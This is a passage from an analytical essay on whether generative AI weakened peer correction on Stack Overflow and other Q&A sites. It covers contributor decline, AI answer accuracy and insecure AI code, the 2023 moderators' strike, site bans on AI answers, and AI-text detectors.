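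Regulars who use AI to polish their answers can still be good checkers, but those who ask AI whether an answer is right are in effect adding the model's opinion to the thread. If ten people consult the same model, their judgments are not independent. A count of the remaining members would not show this loss of independent checking.

### Why steady scores don't mean steady checking

Votes per post are the most reassuring evidence that correction survived. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), the earlier version of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' study, found that voting on posts stayed fairly stable after ChatGPT's release. The researchers infer that the quality of posts had not meaningfully changed, and that people were not just taking their worst questions elsewhere. That inference is reasonable, but stable voting per post does not show that the site had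 as much checking as before.

One reason is the drop in weekly posts, which in the same study fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 within six months. If the average score stayed the same, the total net vote on new posts also fell by a third, while there were still as many old answers to maintain.

A score also doesn't show how many people voted. An answer with 3 upvotes and no downvotes has the same score as one with 13 upvotes and 10 downvotes, even though 23 people voted on the second and ten of them saw something wrong with it. If those ten people and ten of the upvoters had left the site before voting, the score would still be 3.

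The mix of posts changed too. Kim and colleagues cite Helic and Santos's *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025), which found that questions and answers became longer and more complex. This agrees with Han and colleagues' evidence that basic questions declined fastest. Such a change can keep the average score steady even as posts get less attention. Suppose a site has 50 poor posts with a mean score of 0 and 50 good ones with a mean score of 4, for an overall mean of 2. If it later has 10 poor posts that still average 0 and 40 good ones that average 2.5, the overall mean is still 2, even though the mean score of good posts has fallen by more than a third.

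Kim and colleagues measured recognition by acceptance rather than votes, because the public files record each post's vote total up to the day of the download, and a post from 2021 has had longer to collect votes than one from 2023.

Comments matter more than votes for correction, and their number fell. *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms and GPT-3-driven Generative AI* (2024) tracked monthly totals over two years. New comments declined from March 2023 without a month of recovery, while new posts also declined but rose in some months. Registrations held up longer. They dipped in February 2023, recovered in April and May, and stayed below 200,000 a month from June.

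A site with fewer posts is likely to get fewer comments, so comments per post is a more useful measure than total comments. The number of comments that point out a mistake would be better still. Even before ChatGPT, most comments in Zhang and colleagues' sample did not criticise the answer. A large fall in total comments could therefore leave correction unharmed if only the thank-you notes disappeared, while a small fall could do a lot of damage if the regular critics left first.

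Ideally, we would know how many wrong answers members corrected, and how quickly, before and after ChatGPT. A researcher could take answers with known errors from 2021 and from 2025 and count how many received a warning, an edit or a better competing answer within the same number of months after posting. Counts of posts, departures, votes and acceptances measure correction only indirectly.

### A model of questions looking for answerers

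The evidence so far doesn't distinguish people taking their questions to AI in private from a fall in the number of contributors. *When AI Improves Answers but Slows Knowledge Creation* (Sun, 2026) separates the two in a mathematical model of a question site, but the model covers the supply of answers rather than the correction of wrong ones.

#### From a problem to a posted question

Members of a community run into 200 new problems a month. They first try to solve each one privately, with documentation, colleagues or a search engine, and they succeed with half. Of the 100 that remain, they post 80 and drop the other 20. In Sun's notation, *a* is the chance of solving a problem privately and *m* is the chance of posting it if that fails, so the share of problems that reach the site is

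q = m × (1 − a)

If members have 200 problems, can solve half of them privately and post 80% of the rest, they post 80. AI raises *a*, the share they can solve privately. If that share rises to three quarters, 50 problems remain and members post 40 of them.

In the full model, *m* also changes. Writing a good question takes effort, and people do it only if the chance of getting an answer, multiplied by the answer's value to them, exceeds that effort. When answers become less likely, people stop posting even some of the questions that AI could not solve.

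#### From a question to an answer

Members also choose between answering other people's questions and doing their own work. AI makes their own work more productive, so they give up more by answering questions, and some of them stop. In the model, the most able members stop first because they gain the most from their own work. This is consistent with Ching's account of experts leaving, though the reason is different.

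Each remaining contributor can handle one question per period. The chance that a question finds a contributor is therefore

min(1, contributors ÷ questions)

If each contributor answers one question and no two answer the same one, 100 contributors are enough to answer 80 questions. With 30 contributors and 40 questions, a question has a 75% chance of being answered. Halving the number of questions would by itself make answers easier to get, but the number of contributors has fallen by 70%.

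Suppose a contributor who sees a question answers it 80% of the time. Multiplying this by the chance that a contributor sees the question, the chance that it gets answered was 1 × 0.8 = 80% and is now 0.75 × 0.8 = 60%. The site used to gain 64 solutions a month from 80 questions and now gains 24 from 40.

Economist Joshua Gans has argued that the remaining contributors should become more enthusiastic, since AI answers the dull questions and leaves the interesting ones. Sun's model includes this effect, which holds as long as contributors care about adding something useful to the archive. But once enough contributors have left, the enthusiasm of those who remain can't make up for the loss. In this example, even if they answered every question they saw, a question would have only a 75% chance of being answered, below the original 80%.

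#### The two margins

Sun divides the loss of 40 solutions between a *flow margin*, the fall in questions posted, and a *resolution margin*, the fall in the chance that a posted question is answered. Each change is multiplied by the average of the other quantity before and after:

- flow margin: 40 fewer questions × an average chance of 0.7 = 28 solutions
- resolution margin: 0.2 lower chance × an average of 60 questions = 12 solutions

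This accounting doesn't identify causes, because a lower chance of getting an answer also discourages people from posting. But it leads to a testable prediction. If AI only diverted questions and every contributor stayed as active as before, the remaining questions would be at least as likely to be answered. So if a site with too few contributors sees both its questions and its answer rate fall, some contributors must have left or cut back.

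The number of questions on Stack Overflow fell. Sun cites a 2025 paper by Li, which found that the most active answerers cut back disproportionately. This is consistent with contributor thinning, but Sun says it is still an open empirical question whether askers have become less likely to get an answer. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate that posts overall fell more than questions did in the first six months, so there were fewer answers per question. That could be a sign of thinning, but it could equally mean that easy questions, which may attract several answers each, had gone elsewhere. Kim and colleagues' acceptance figures don't settle this, because they give the share of answers that askers accepted, not the share of questions that got an answer.

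#### The feedback through the archive

Solutions accumulate in a public archive, which also decays as software changes and links break. If K is the size of the archive, λ is the share that becomes useless each period and h is the number of new solutions, then

K next period = (1 − λ) × K + h

The archive stops shrinking when h equals λK. If 2% of it goes out of date every month, 64 new solutions a month can sustain an archive of 3,200, and 24 can sustain only 1,200. This simple version keeps h fixed, but in Sun's model h depends on the archive. A larger archive makes new answers easier to write because contributors have more to build on. It also improves the AI tools that draw on it, and as those tools improve, more people ask their questions in private chats and more contributors return to their own work. Sun calls this a self-undermining feedback.

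In Sun's numerical example, AI reduces the archive's long-run size by about 41%, from 2.64 units to 1.55. If the archive falls below a minimum of about 0.15 units, answering is so difficult that the site can't replace what it loses, and the archive shrinks towards nothing. AI barely changes this minimum but leaves the archive closer to it. The numbers come from illustrative settings, so they aren't forecasts for Stack Overflow.

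The feedback can also protect the site. In the model, a shrinking archive makes AI tools worse, which gives people more reason to return. But this works only as long as the tools need the archive. To the extent that newer tools learn from documentation, source code and the results of programs they run, they may keep improving while the archive decays, and people would then lose that reason to return.

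#### Why sharing AI solutions repairs only one margin

One remedy is to publish the solutions that people work out with AI. A chatbot that searched Stack Overflow and found nothing could ask its user whether to post the solution there. In the example, members now solve 150 problems a month in private. If they published 40 of those solutions, the site would again gain 64 a month, as it did before AI. In Sun's numerical example, publishing a little over half of the useful private solutions removes the danger of collapse. With less favourable settings, even publishing all of them would not be enough.

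Sharing makes up for questions that no longer reach the site. It does not directly help someone who posts a question that AI could not solve, because there are still 30 contributors for 40 questions and that person still has a 60% chance of an answer. Such questions are likely to be the hard and unusual ones for which people most need each other. Sun proposes to address this second loss by keeping contributors involved through reputation, visibility and community norms.

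The model also treats every solution as a gain, correct or not, although Sun warns that unfiltered AI output could degrade the archive. This is the main difficulty for peer correction. When 100 contributors faced 80 questions, 20 of them had nothing to answer and could have read other people's answers instead. With 30 contributors and 40 questions, no one is free, and someone would also have to check each of the 40 published AI solutions.

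## Whether votes and comments catch wrong AI answers

When someone posts an AI answer publicly, other members can vote and comment on it, so it gets more checking than it would in a private chat. But those checks help only if readers can tell a good AI answer from a bad one.

### Reactions to AI answers on Naver Knowledge iN

The most detailed evidence on how readers react comes from outside programming. In *LLMs Killed Q&A Stars?*, Shin and Son (2026) studied Naver Knowledge iN, South Korea's most popular question site, which covers topics from health to shopping. They collected 1,457,709 answers posted between late 2020 and 2025, about 6% of them on IT and technology.

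The team built a detector to find the AI answers. They trained and tested it on 50,000 human answers from before ChatGPT's release and 50,000 AI answers. Some of the AI answers came from the site's own bot, and the rest came from nine language models given real questions from the site. The team tried nine detection methods, kept the best three, and trained a small statistical model to combine their scores, a technique called stacking. On answers held back for testing, the detector wrongly flagged 0.98% of human answers and missed 1.48% of AI answers.

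The detector flagged 75,558 answers, or 5.18% of the total. The share peaked at 26.91% in the third quarter of 2023. Because human answers far outnumber AI ones, even a 0.98% error rate implies that roughly 14,000 of the flagged answers, nearly a fifth, came from people. The true number may be higher, since the detector flagged up to 1.57% of answers in the quarters to the end of 2022, when hardly anyone had ChatGPT. The detector's test also used unedited model output, so it may do worse on answers that people rewrote before posting. These misclassifications would make any real difference between AI and human answers look smaller than it was.

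| Reaction | AI answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes per answer | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Downvotes per answer | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Share selected by the asker as best | 42.8% | 43.9% |
| Average tone of comments (0 = negative, 1 = positive) | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Shin and Son conclude that votes and selection showed no clear difference between AI and human answers. That fits the upvotes and selections, but AI answers received 40% fewer downvotes, and the confidence intervals for the two groups don't overlap. This doesn't necessarily mean readers thought the AI answers were better. Many of the human answers date from before 2023, so readers had longer to downvote them. In a sample of 1,000 answers of each kind, the human answers were also more often advertising (22% against 16%), which readers may have disliked whether or not it was accurate.

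The team scored the comments with a language model it had trained on film reviews, and those on AI answers were more positive on average. They also seem to have been rarer. The team collected 8,912 comments on AI answers and 361,056 on human ones, or about 12 and 26 per hundred answers. Part of that gap may again be due to age, but a shortage of comments would matter more for correction than their tone.

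Some readers noticed that a model had written the answer. Sixteen of the 100 most negative comments on AI answers said so, compared with none of the 100 most negative comments on human answers.

### As good, or just as convincing?

Readers may have treated the AI and human answers alike because the two were about equally good, or because they couldn't tell that the AI answers were worse. Shin and Son did not check whether the answers were correct, so their data fit both explanations.

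Equal average scores for AI and human answers don't show whether votes catch wrong answers. Suppose a site has 100 AI answers and 100 human answers, and 80 in each group are right. If readers give every right answer two upvotes and every wrong answer none, both groups average 1.6 upvotes. The averages would be the same if readers couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones and gave each kind 1.6 upvotes on average. A useful test would compare the scores of right AI answers with those of wrong AI answers.

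The first reading is plausible for much of what people ask on Naver. About 72% of the sampled AI answers shared facts or explanations, which language models are often good at. People who posted AI answers were also somewhat more likely to hold the site's expert badge (13.7% against 9.8%), and some presumably checked the text first. But the badge can also mislead readers, because its holder may have barely read the AI answer they posted. Members earn the badge partly by having enough answers selected, and it lets them sell consultations, so they have a commercial reason to post many impressive answers.

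These signals were weak even before AI, which supports the second reading. Stack Overflow scores at that time did not distinguish secure code from insecure code. Acceptance is a rough guide at best. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), human judges who saw only the text of questions and answers picked the same best answer as the asker 66% of the time. In some of the other cases, the judges may have been wrong, or the asker may have known something about the problem that they didn't. Still, if people disagree this often about human answers, there is little reason to expect acceptance to work better on AI answers.

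### Why wrong answers convinced readers in 2023

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) checked the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions by comparing them with the accepted answers and with documentation. They used the free version, which then ran on GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. They found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. An answer counted as wrong if it contained even one wrong statement, so many of these answers may still have been partly useful.

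The team then showed 12 programmers, 11 of them students, pairs of answers in the same format, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. The participants had 20 minutes to judge how correct the answers were. They could search the web and run the code, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the same question. They failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time.

In interviews afterwards, seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had made them believe a wrong answer. ChatGPT also wrote more, averaging 266 tokens (words or parts of words) an answer against 214 for people. In a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs, its language was more formal and confident, while people warned more often about the side effects of a solution. On a question site, long explanations and a confident tone were some evidence that an answer was right, because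 people who could write that way often knew the subject, but a language model can write that way whether or not its answer is right.

The participants still rated the human answers as more correct on average (4.4 out of 5 against 3.2) and preferred them 65% of the time. They could also tell which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, so they were better at recognising AI answers than at recognising wrong ones. Labels identifying AI answers might therefore add less than hoped. Familiarity with the topic made no significant difference to whether participants overlooked errors, though a study of 12 people could have detected only a large effect.

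This experiment is closer to a private chat than to a question site, because each participant worked alone. If three such readers judged an answer independently, all three would miss an error only about 6% of the time (0.39³). Posting in public would help less than this estimate suggests, because the same fluent explanation can mislead all three. Most readers of an answer are also trying to fix their own problem, whereas the researchers asked these participants to judge correctness.

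### Where the early models failed

In Kabir and colleagues' sample, 54% of the wrong answers contained a conceptual error, usually because ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. Only 28% had an error in the code. Of the code errors, 48% were wrong logic, 39% were wrong use of a library or function, and just 2% were syntax errors, which stop a program from running. ChatGPT made errors in 58% of its answers to the least-viewed questions and 45% of its answers to the most-viewed.

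*LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2025) examined which topics were hardest for GPT-3.5 and a small version of Meta's LLaMA-2. The researchers gave both models 768 questions and measured how similar their answers were to the accepted ones. Questions about frameworks and libraries (ready-made code that programmers build on) made up about 40% of GPT-3.5's least similar answers but only 24% of its most similar ones. Both models had trouble with unpopular features and with unwritten conventions that experienced users knew. In one case, a user couldn't log in with a valid password. The accepted answer explained that the program had to hash the password (scramble it irreversibly) before creating the user. ChatGPT gave general advice about credentials and missed the cause.

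Similarity is a poor measure of correctness, though, as the team's own examples show. One LLaMA-2 answer scored 0.89 out of 1 for similarity even though its code returned the wrong half of each pair in a Java map. ChatGPT correctly said that another task was impossible but scored 0.10 because it went on to suggest alternatives. The finding about frameworks is therefore tentative, but it fits Kabir's result on obscure questions.

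Fewer readers know an obscure framework, so votes may have been least informative on the subjects where AI answers were least reliable. Human answers also had problems on some of the same subjects. Zhang and colleagues found that answers about Android and the server framework Node.js were among the most likely to go out of date.

### How far the early error rates are out of date

The 52% is out of date as an error rate for current models. By late 2024, models were already doing much better on similar questions. *StackEval* (2024) tested them on real Stack Overflow questions, and according to PromptLayer's *Can LLMs Really Assist Coders*, up to 95.5% of answers were acceptable. Scores were clearly lower on a second set of newer questions, which the models could not have seen in training. "Acceptable" is also a looser standard than "free of errors", and the automatic judge that scored the answers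 was right only 84.4% of the time.

Models did much worse on tests of factual recall. On the short factual programming questions in *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 62.1%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55.4% and GPT-4o scored 50.7%. The gap between the two benchmarks suggests that quoting a single accuracy figure can mislead, because accuracy depends heavily on which questions the researchers choose.

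In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) studied how a 21,000-line program was written entirely by Anthropic's Claude models. He split Claude's 678 responses into separate claims and had two AI models check a large sample of them against the code and the project's history. A person then reviewed 400 of the verdicts and rarely disagreed. Claude's statements of simple fact were accurate 94% of the time, while its explanations of existing code and diagnoses of problems were accurate about 90% of the time.

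Each response contained many claims, so these small error rates added up, and 22% to 23% of responses had at least one inaccuracy. That is less than half of Kabir's 52%, by a similarly strict standard. But this was one user's project, and Claude could inspect and run the code it was describing, which ChatGPT in 2023 could not. A direct comparison would require asking a current model Kabir's 517 questions. I would guess that it would do much better on common questions about established tools, with a smaller improvement on new or obscure ones.

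Some faults have also become rarer without disappearing. Early models sometimes told programmers to install packages that did not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found that they still did this, though less often than models from 2024.

### Can running the code replace other people?

These improvements raise the serious objection that programmers may not need other people to correct AI answers if those answers are right more often than human ones. To use invented numbers, if 30% of human answers are wrong and peers fix half of them, 15% remain wrong. An AI that is wrong 10% of the time is then the better source even if nobody ever corrects it. The objection is quite believable because Stack Overflow members left many errors in place for years.

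Programmers can also run the code, and a crash is obvious however polished the explanation. Agents now run code themselves. In Leith's project, tests exposed errors in 15 of 105 rounds of code-writing, and Claude fixed them before saving the work to the project's history. Only four of the 15 were faults in the program itself. Eight were faults in the tests, which Claude had also written, and in the other three Claude had failed to update a test after a correct change.

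How much this replaces depends on the kind of error. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that checks a user's password and turns away suspended accounts, and gets this Python code:

```python
def can_log_in(db, name, password):
    digest = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
    query = f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}' AND digest = '{digest}'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchone() is not None
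```

If the answer had misspelt `execute`, the program would have crashed. If it had ended in `is None`, correct passwords would have failed and wrong ones would have worked. The programmer would notice either mistake within a minute. The code as written passes the obvious test, because Alice's password lets her in and a wrong password doesn't. It still has three faults:

- **A security hole.** Anyone who enters `alice' --` as the name can log in as Alice without her password. The quotation mark ends the name, and the two hyphens make the database ignore the rest of the line, including the password check.
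- **An obsolete method.** MD5 is so fast to compute that an attacker who steals the database can guess huge numbers of passwords.
- **A misread requirement.** The function never checks whether an account is suspended.

Running the code can expose such faults by luck. A user called O'Brien would crash this function because the apostrophe breaks the query, and a careful programmer who investigated the crash would find the security hole. Otherwise someone has to think of the right test, which requires much of the knowledge needed to avoid the fault.

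In benchmarks, working AI code is often insecure. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 186 tasks based on features that human programmers had once written with a vulnerability, then tested separately whether the code worked and whether it was secure. The best agent, using Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code in 57% of tasks and code that was both working and secure in 11.8%. Telling the agents which type of weakness to avoid made the code more secure, but lowered the share of solutions that worked by about 7 percentage points.

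Newer models are better, though the headline numbers make the improvement look small. On the same benchmark, *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) found that even the best current agents left working but insecure code in about four in ten tasks, compared with 45% for Claude 4 Sonnet. But an agent that gets more tasks working has more chances to produce insecure code that works. If a current agent got 80% of tasks working, for example, about half of its working solutions would be insecure, compared with 79% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Kadam also found that stronger models wrote more secure code in general.

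*SecureVibe* (2026) found that, among working solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the secure ones more often involved planning and testing for the specific security requirement. An agent can therefore run its code many times and still miss a vulnerability if none of its tests check for it.

Peers were not good at finding security holes either, as the certificate code on Stack Overflow showed, so programmers who rely on running AI code to check it lose little protection against them. They lose more protection against obsolete methods and misread requirements. Commenters often spotted outdated advice within a day, and an experienced reader can see, without running anything, that an answer has solved the wrong problem.

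Accuracy also doesn't determine how far an error spreads. If a model gives thousands of people the same flawed login function in private chats, each can run it, see it work and move on. Each person has to discover the flaw separately.

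## Stack Exchange's bans on AI answers and the 2023 moderators' strike

On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow banned answers written by the chatbot. The site's moderators had decided that votes and comments could not keep up with AI answers. According to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, the moderators called the rule temporary and said that the chance of getting a correct answer from ChatGPT was "quite low" and that its answers were "substantially harmful" to the site.

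ChatGPT let people post wrong answers faster than ever before. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *SOGPTSpotter* that many people trying out ChatGPT lacked the expertise to check its answers, and each answer still needed a careful read by someone who knew the subject. In one example, ChatGPT tells a programmer to undo a saved change with `git delete commit`, a plausible-looking command that does not exist. If, hypothetically, pasting an answer takes one minute and checking it takes ten, one person posting for an hour would create ten hours of checking.

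The ban also let moderators delete an answer because a model had written it, without first working out whether it was right. Before the ban, they had no quick way to remove a well-written but wrong answer, because Stack Overflow did not normally delete answers for being wrong. The change saved time, but moderators now had to judge who had written an answer, which is harder to verify than whether its code works because there is no test for it comparable to running the code.

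### Why moderators went on strike

Other sites in the network soon announced their own bans. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how moderators enforced them using both their own judgement and detection software. They deleted suspected AI answers and sometimes suspended the people who had posted them.

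On 29 May 2023, the company that runs Stack Exchange privately told moderators to stop suspending people for suspected AI answers. The next day it published a policy that differed from the private instructions. In an open letter quoted by the developer news site DevClass, the moderators said they could no longer remove answers for being AI-generated "outside of exceedingly narrow circumstances".

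Staff justified the change by saying that their tests of AI detectors had found a high rate of false positives, possibly up to 30%. But Wu, Ajmani and colleagues report in *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (2025) that moderators felt unfairly blamed for trusting detectors and driving away newcomers. The moderators said they relied mainly on their own rules of thumb.

The strike began on 5 June. By then members had downvoted the company's announcement at least 283 times, according to Gizmodo's *Stack Overflow Moderators Stop Work in Protest of Lax AI-Generated Content Guidelines*. IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023) reported that by 9 June more than 1,100 people had signed the open letter, including over 100 of the network's 538 elected moderators. Moderators stopped moderating, and many ordinary members stopped asking, answering and voting.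 A moderator known as Mithical told IT Brew that spam now often stayed up for half an hour or more. Another moderator told Wu and colleagues that smaller sites could cope without moderators for five days, but that Stack Overflow's queues would fill up immediately.

AI set off the strike, but Wu and colleagues trace it to older grievances. They analysed 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and staff. Many still resented the company for removing a well-known moderator, Monica, without warning in 2019. A former moderator doubted that the same AI problem would have caused a strike in 2015, before members lost trust in the company. The company had also stopped publishing its regular download of all the network's posts, which members saw as breaking its promise to keep their work freely available.

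Another complaint was about a proposal to let people vote without first earning reputation, a threshold that the strikers saw as quality control.

The study is a better source on the strikers' reasons than on the company's. All the messages came from 15 threads, and the team recruited its 14 interviewees partly through a chat server that moderators had set up during the strike. None of the interviewees worked for the company at the time.

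The two sides reached an agreement on 2 August, and the organisers called off the strike on 7 August. The company replaced the May policy with one that let moderators enforce the bans again. It also promised to give moderators at least seven business days to comment on any binding network-wide policy, and to keep the data downloads and the Data Explorer, the source of most published question counts. A post on the network's literature site, *Special thanks to Mithical for their role*, says the agreement "significantly improved" moderators' ability to deal with AI content. According to DevClass, members argued about whether the strike was over, but moderation seemed back to normal.

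Some of the strikers did not come back. A few had already split their time between Stack Exchange and Codidact, a similar site run by a non-profit, and the strike persuaded them to leave Stack Exchange altogether. Others put more effort into blogs and personal projects. Wu and colleagues do not estimate how many left. Codidact stayed small, and one former moderator who helped set up an alternative site concluded that "communities don’t migrate. Communities fragment." This contributor thinning had more to do with how the company handled AI than with AI's ability to answer questions.

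The strike also slightly complicates the evidence on who stopped answering. Kim and colleagues' data cover the year after ChatGPT's release, including two months when some committed members were withholding answers. But the strike probably explains little of the decline, because the 1,100 early signatories came from the whole network, and Kim and colleagues counted 20,650 frequent answerers on Stack Overflow alone.

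### The rules in 2026

Stack Overflow's temporary ban was still in force in February 2026, when Ma, Chen and colleagues described it as current. The site's help page, as summarised in DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*, justifies the ban by saying that users expect people to have written the answers, that AI can't reliably cite its sources, and that anyone who wanted an AI answer could already have got one elsewhere. These reasons don't depend on high error rates, and the last gets stronger as models improve. The company has nevertheless tested its own AI answers on some sites.

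The Stack Exchange network has no single rule on AI-generated content. Software Engineering Stack Exchange's *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence* bars it altogether. Moderators will probably delete it, which also removes any reputation it earned, and they may suspend people who keep posting it. MathOverflow's page of the same title lists the same penalties only for AI-generated mathematics, which apparently leaves users free to use AI on their prose.

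Sites can also remind people of the rule with a banner. In a trial on Stack Overflow, a banner reduced the number of posts that members flagged as AI-generated and had no significant effect on how many questions got answers, according to Stack Exchange (2024). The fall in flags suggests that some people had not known about the ban or had not taken it seriously, although others may have disguised their AI answers better.

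### What happened on sites that banned AI answers

Ma, He and colleagues studied how the bans affected questions and answers. Eighteen Stack Exchange communities had announced a ban by April 2023. The team matched them with communities that had not, using traits such as age, daily questions, answers per question, deleted answers and whether the subject was scientific or technical. After matching, 15 communities with bans and 85 without remained. They used difference-in-differences to compare weekly activity in the two groups from ChatGPT's release to early April 2023.

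The bans seem to have reduced AI answers. Detection software classed 3.6% of about 230,000 answers as AI-written. Before the bans, the share was similar in the communities that introduced them and those that didn't. It then fell sharply in the communities with bans and rose slightly in the others.

| Change after a ban | All communities | Science and technology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
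| Questions | +13%* | +6% | +22%* |
| Answers per question | −1% | −4% | +3% |
| Share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours | −3.3 points* | −0.7 points | −6.7 points* |

An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level. The percentages are approximate because the model used logarithms. The team chose eight hours because accepted answers took, on average, that long to arrive.

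The paper reports the fall in quick acceptance as 3.3%, which makes it sound smaller than it was. Before that, only about 16% of questions got an accepted answer within eight hours, so a drop of 3.3 percentage points cut that share by roughly a fifth.

The team argues that contributors had been using AI to write acceptable answers quickly, and that the ban slowed them down. Askers may instead have been accepting plausible but wrong AI answers, in which case losing those answers would be an improvement. Two people rated ChatGPT's answers to 1,612 questions to measure its reliability in each community. Quick acceptance fell by 5.1 points in communities where its answers were more reliable and barely fell where they were less reliable. This favours the team's explanation, since a ban that mainly removed convincing mistakes should have had more effect where ChatGPT made more of them. Questions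 also became longer and more subjective after the bans, which may have slowed answers too.

The rise in questions, by contrast, occurred mainly in communities where ChatGPT was less reliable, perhaps because people were more willing to ask when they expected a person to reply.

These results provide little information about programming sites. In the science and technology communities, none of the three changes was statistically significant, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect of the bans. The 95% confidence interval for questions runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 21%, and the one for quick acceptance runs from a fall of 3.6 points to a rise of 2.2. Both intervals include the average effect across all communities.

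Stack Overflow was almost certainly not in the matched sample either. The sample's busiest community received about 525 questions in its busiest week, while Stack Overflow was getting around 25,000 a week when ChatGPT came out. The effect across all communities was also no longer significant when the team used a method better suited to bans that start on different dates, although the effects on non-technical communities remained.

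An earlier working paper by Wang and Zheng, *Can banning AI-generated content save user-generated Q&A platforms?* (2024), suggests the opposite. According to a summary by Ma, He and colleagues, it found that the numbers of questions and answers both fell after the ban, in data mostly from Stack Overflow. Wang and Zheng argue that the ban reduced the supply of answers, which made the site less useful to people with questions.

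The two findings can both be true because they describe different kinds of sites. A ban on AI answers might attract people who want personal advice from other people, but not programmers who just want working code. Stack Overflow's ban is also much harder to study because it came so soon after ChatGPT's release that weekly data can barely separate their effects. The same problem affects *Unraveling the Impact*, which found that the language of Stack Overflow's answers changed relative to Reddit after the ban.

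Fewer answers also would not necessarily mean worse checking. If nobody had verified the missing answers, the remaining members had less to review. None of these studies measured how many wrong answers stayed uncorrected.

### Detecting AI answers and the cost of mistakes

A ban also depends on moderators recognising AI answers. Ma, Chen and colleagues built a detector that has ChatGPT answer the same question, then measures how closely the posted answer resembles ChatGPT's. In tests it scored about 98 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed AI answers and false alarms. The score fell to between 94 and 96 when the researchers disguised the AI text by replacing words or paraphrasing it, and to between 91 and 93 on answers from other companies' models.

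The team then tried it on 50,000 real Stack Overflow answers posted between ChatGPT's release and April 2024, and it flagged 146. For 50 of these, the researchers submitted suggested edits that replaced the text with a note that the answer was AI-generated and might mislead. Reviewers accepted 47 of the edits, and the site removed those answers.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that a model wrote all 47. The reviewers could see the accusation and may have trusted it. A better test would have included answers from before ChatGPT, to see how many the reviewers would also agree to remove. Two of the three rejected cases were very short answers, and the third was mostly code. Weakness on short answers and code is a problem on a programming site, where a good answer is often one sentence and a snippet.

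The trial is better evidence about false alarms than about missed AI answers. Even if people had written all 146 flagged answers, the detector would have wrongly flagged only about 0.3% of the sample, but nobody checked the other 49,854 for AI text. The software that Ma, He and colleagues used on other Stack Exchange sites flagged a share about 12 times as large. Earlier deletions on Stack Overflow or different habits across sites may explain some of the difference, but the trial's detector may also have missed many AI answers, or the other may have wrongly flagged too many human ones.

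The detector used on Naver wrongly flagged only about 1% of human answers, yet nearly a fifth of its flags were false. Stack Exchange's upper figure for wrongly flagged human answers was 30%. If 36 of every 1,000 answers are AI-written, in line with the 3.6% above, a detector with that error rate that catches 35 of them would also flag 289 human answers, and nearly nine in ten of its flags would be false. Moderators could reduce these errors by looking for other evidence, such as someone posting ten long answers in ten minutes. Stack Exchange was therefore right to worry about deletions based on a detector alone, but its objection was weaker against moderators who used a detector as one clue among several.

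Some AI text remained despite the bans. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* tracked 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "furthermore", in 3.8 million answers on 170 sites, excluding Stack Overflow. From the second quarter of 2023, the share of answers with these words was about 14% above its earlier trend. The largest rise among 1,000 comparison lists of ordinary words was about 7%. Some of the increase may come from people picking up the words from AI text.

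The rise was about 29% on the third of sites where answers received the fewest edits before ChatGPT, and there was none on the third with the most. How often authors edited their own answers predicted this difference, and edits by other people added little to the prediction. The difference therefore may not mean that people avoided posting AI text where others were likely to correct it. Sites where authors keep revising their work may instead attract people who prefer to write it themselves.

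The same study shows how little of the moderators' work outsiders can observe. They can find deleted answers only by comparing an older public copy of the data with a newer one. Between September 2023 and April 2024, 4,663 of 3.55 million answers disappeared, and only 1,867 of those were written after ChatGPT's release. On sites with a lot of code, the deleted answers written after the release used the marker words at nearly twice the rate of those that stayed, which is consistent with moderators removing AI text. The comparison misses answers deleted before September 2023, including any removed in the first months of the bans. The study also lacks data on which sites had bans, so it can't show whether the bans worked.

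Moderators who demand stronger evidence will accuse fewer people falsely but leave more AI answers up. Someone falsely accused can lose their answer, the reputation it earned and possibly their account. A newcomer may well not post again, and readers lose an answer that may have been correct.

An undetected AI answer does the most harm when it is wrong, because readers may assume that someone with experience wrote it. But even correct AI answers can weaken later checking, because they earn reputation for the people who post them. Wu and colleagues report that many newcomers posted AI answers to gain points quickly, often without checking them much. A new member can start downvoting other people's posts after receiving thirteen upvotes on answers, and members with enough points can edit those posts without review. Someone who has only pasted text from a chatbot can therefore gain the power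 to correct people who know the subject.

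## Trials in which people approve AI answers before others see them

When a site bans AI answers, moderators still have to find and delete them, and readers may copy the code first. Alternatively, a site can hide each AI answer until somebody has checked it. Stack Exchange began a trial of this approach, called Answer Assistant, in December 2024. A language model drafted answers, and members decided whether to publish them.

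### How Answer Assistant worked

The trial ran on four of the network's smaller sites, with their moderators' agreement. Web Applications, a site about using online services, started on 5 December and dropped out after the first round. Raspberry Pi (about a small, cheap computer), User Experience, and Arts and Crafts joined on 17 December. Stack Overflow, which still banned members from posting AI answers, did not take part.

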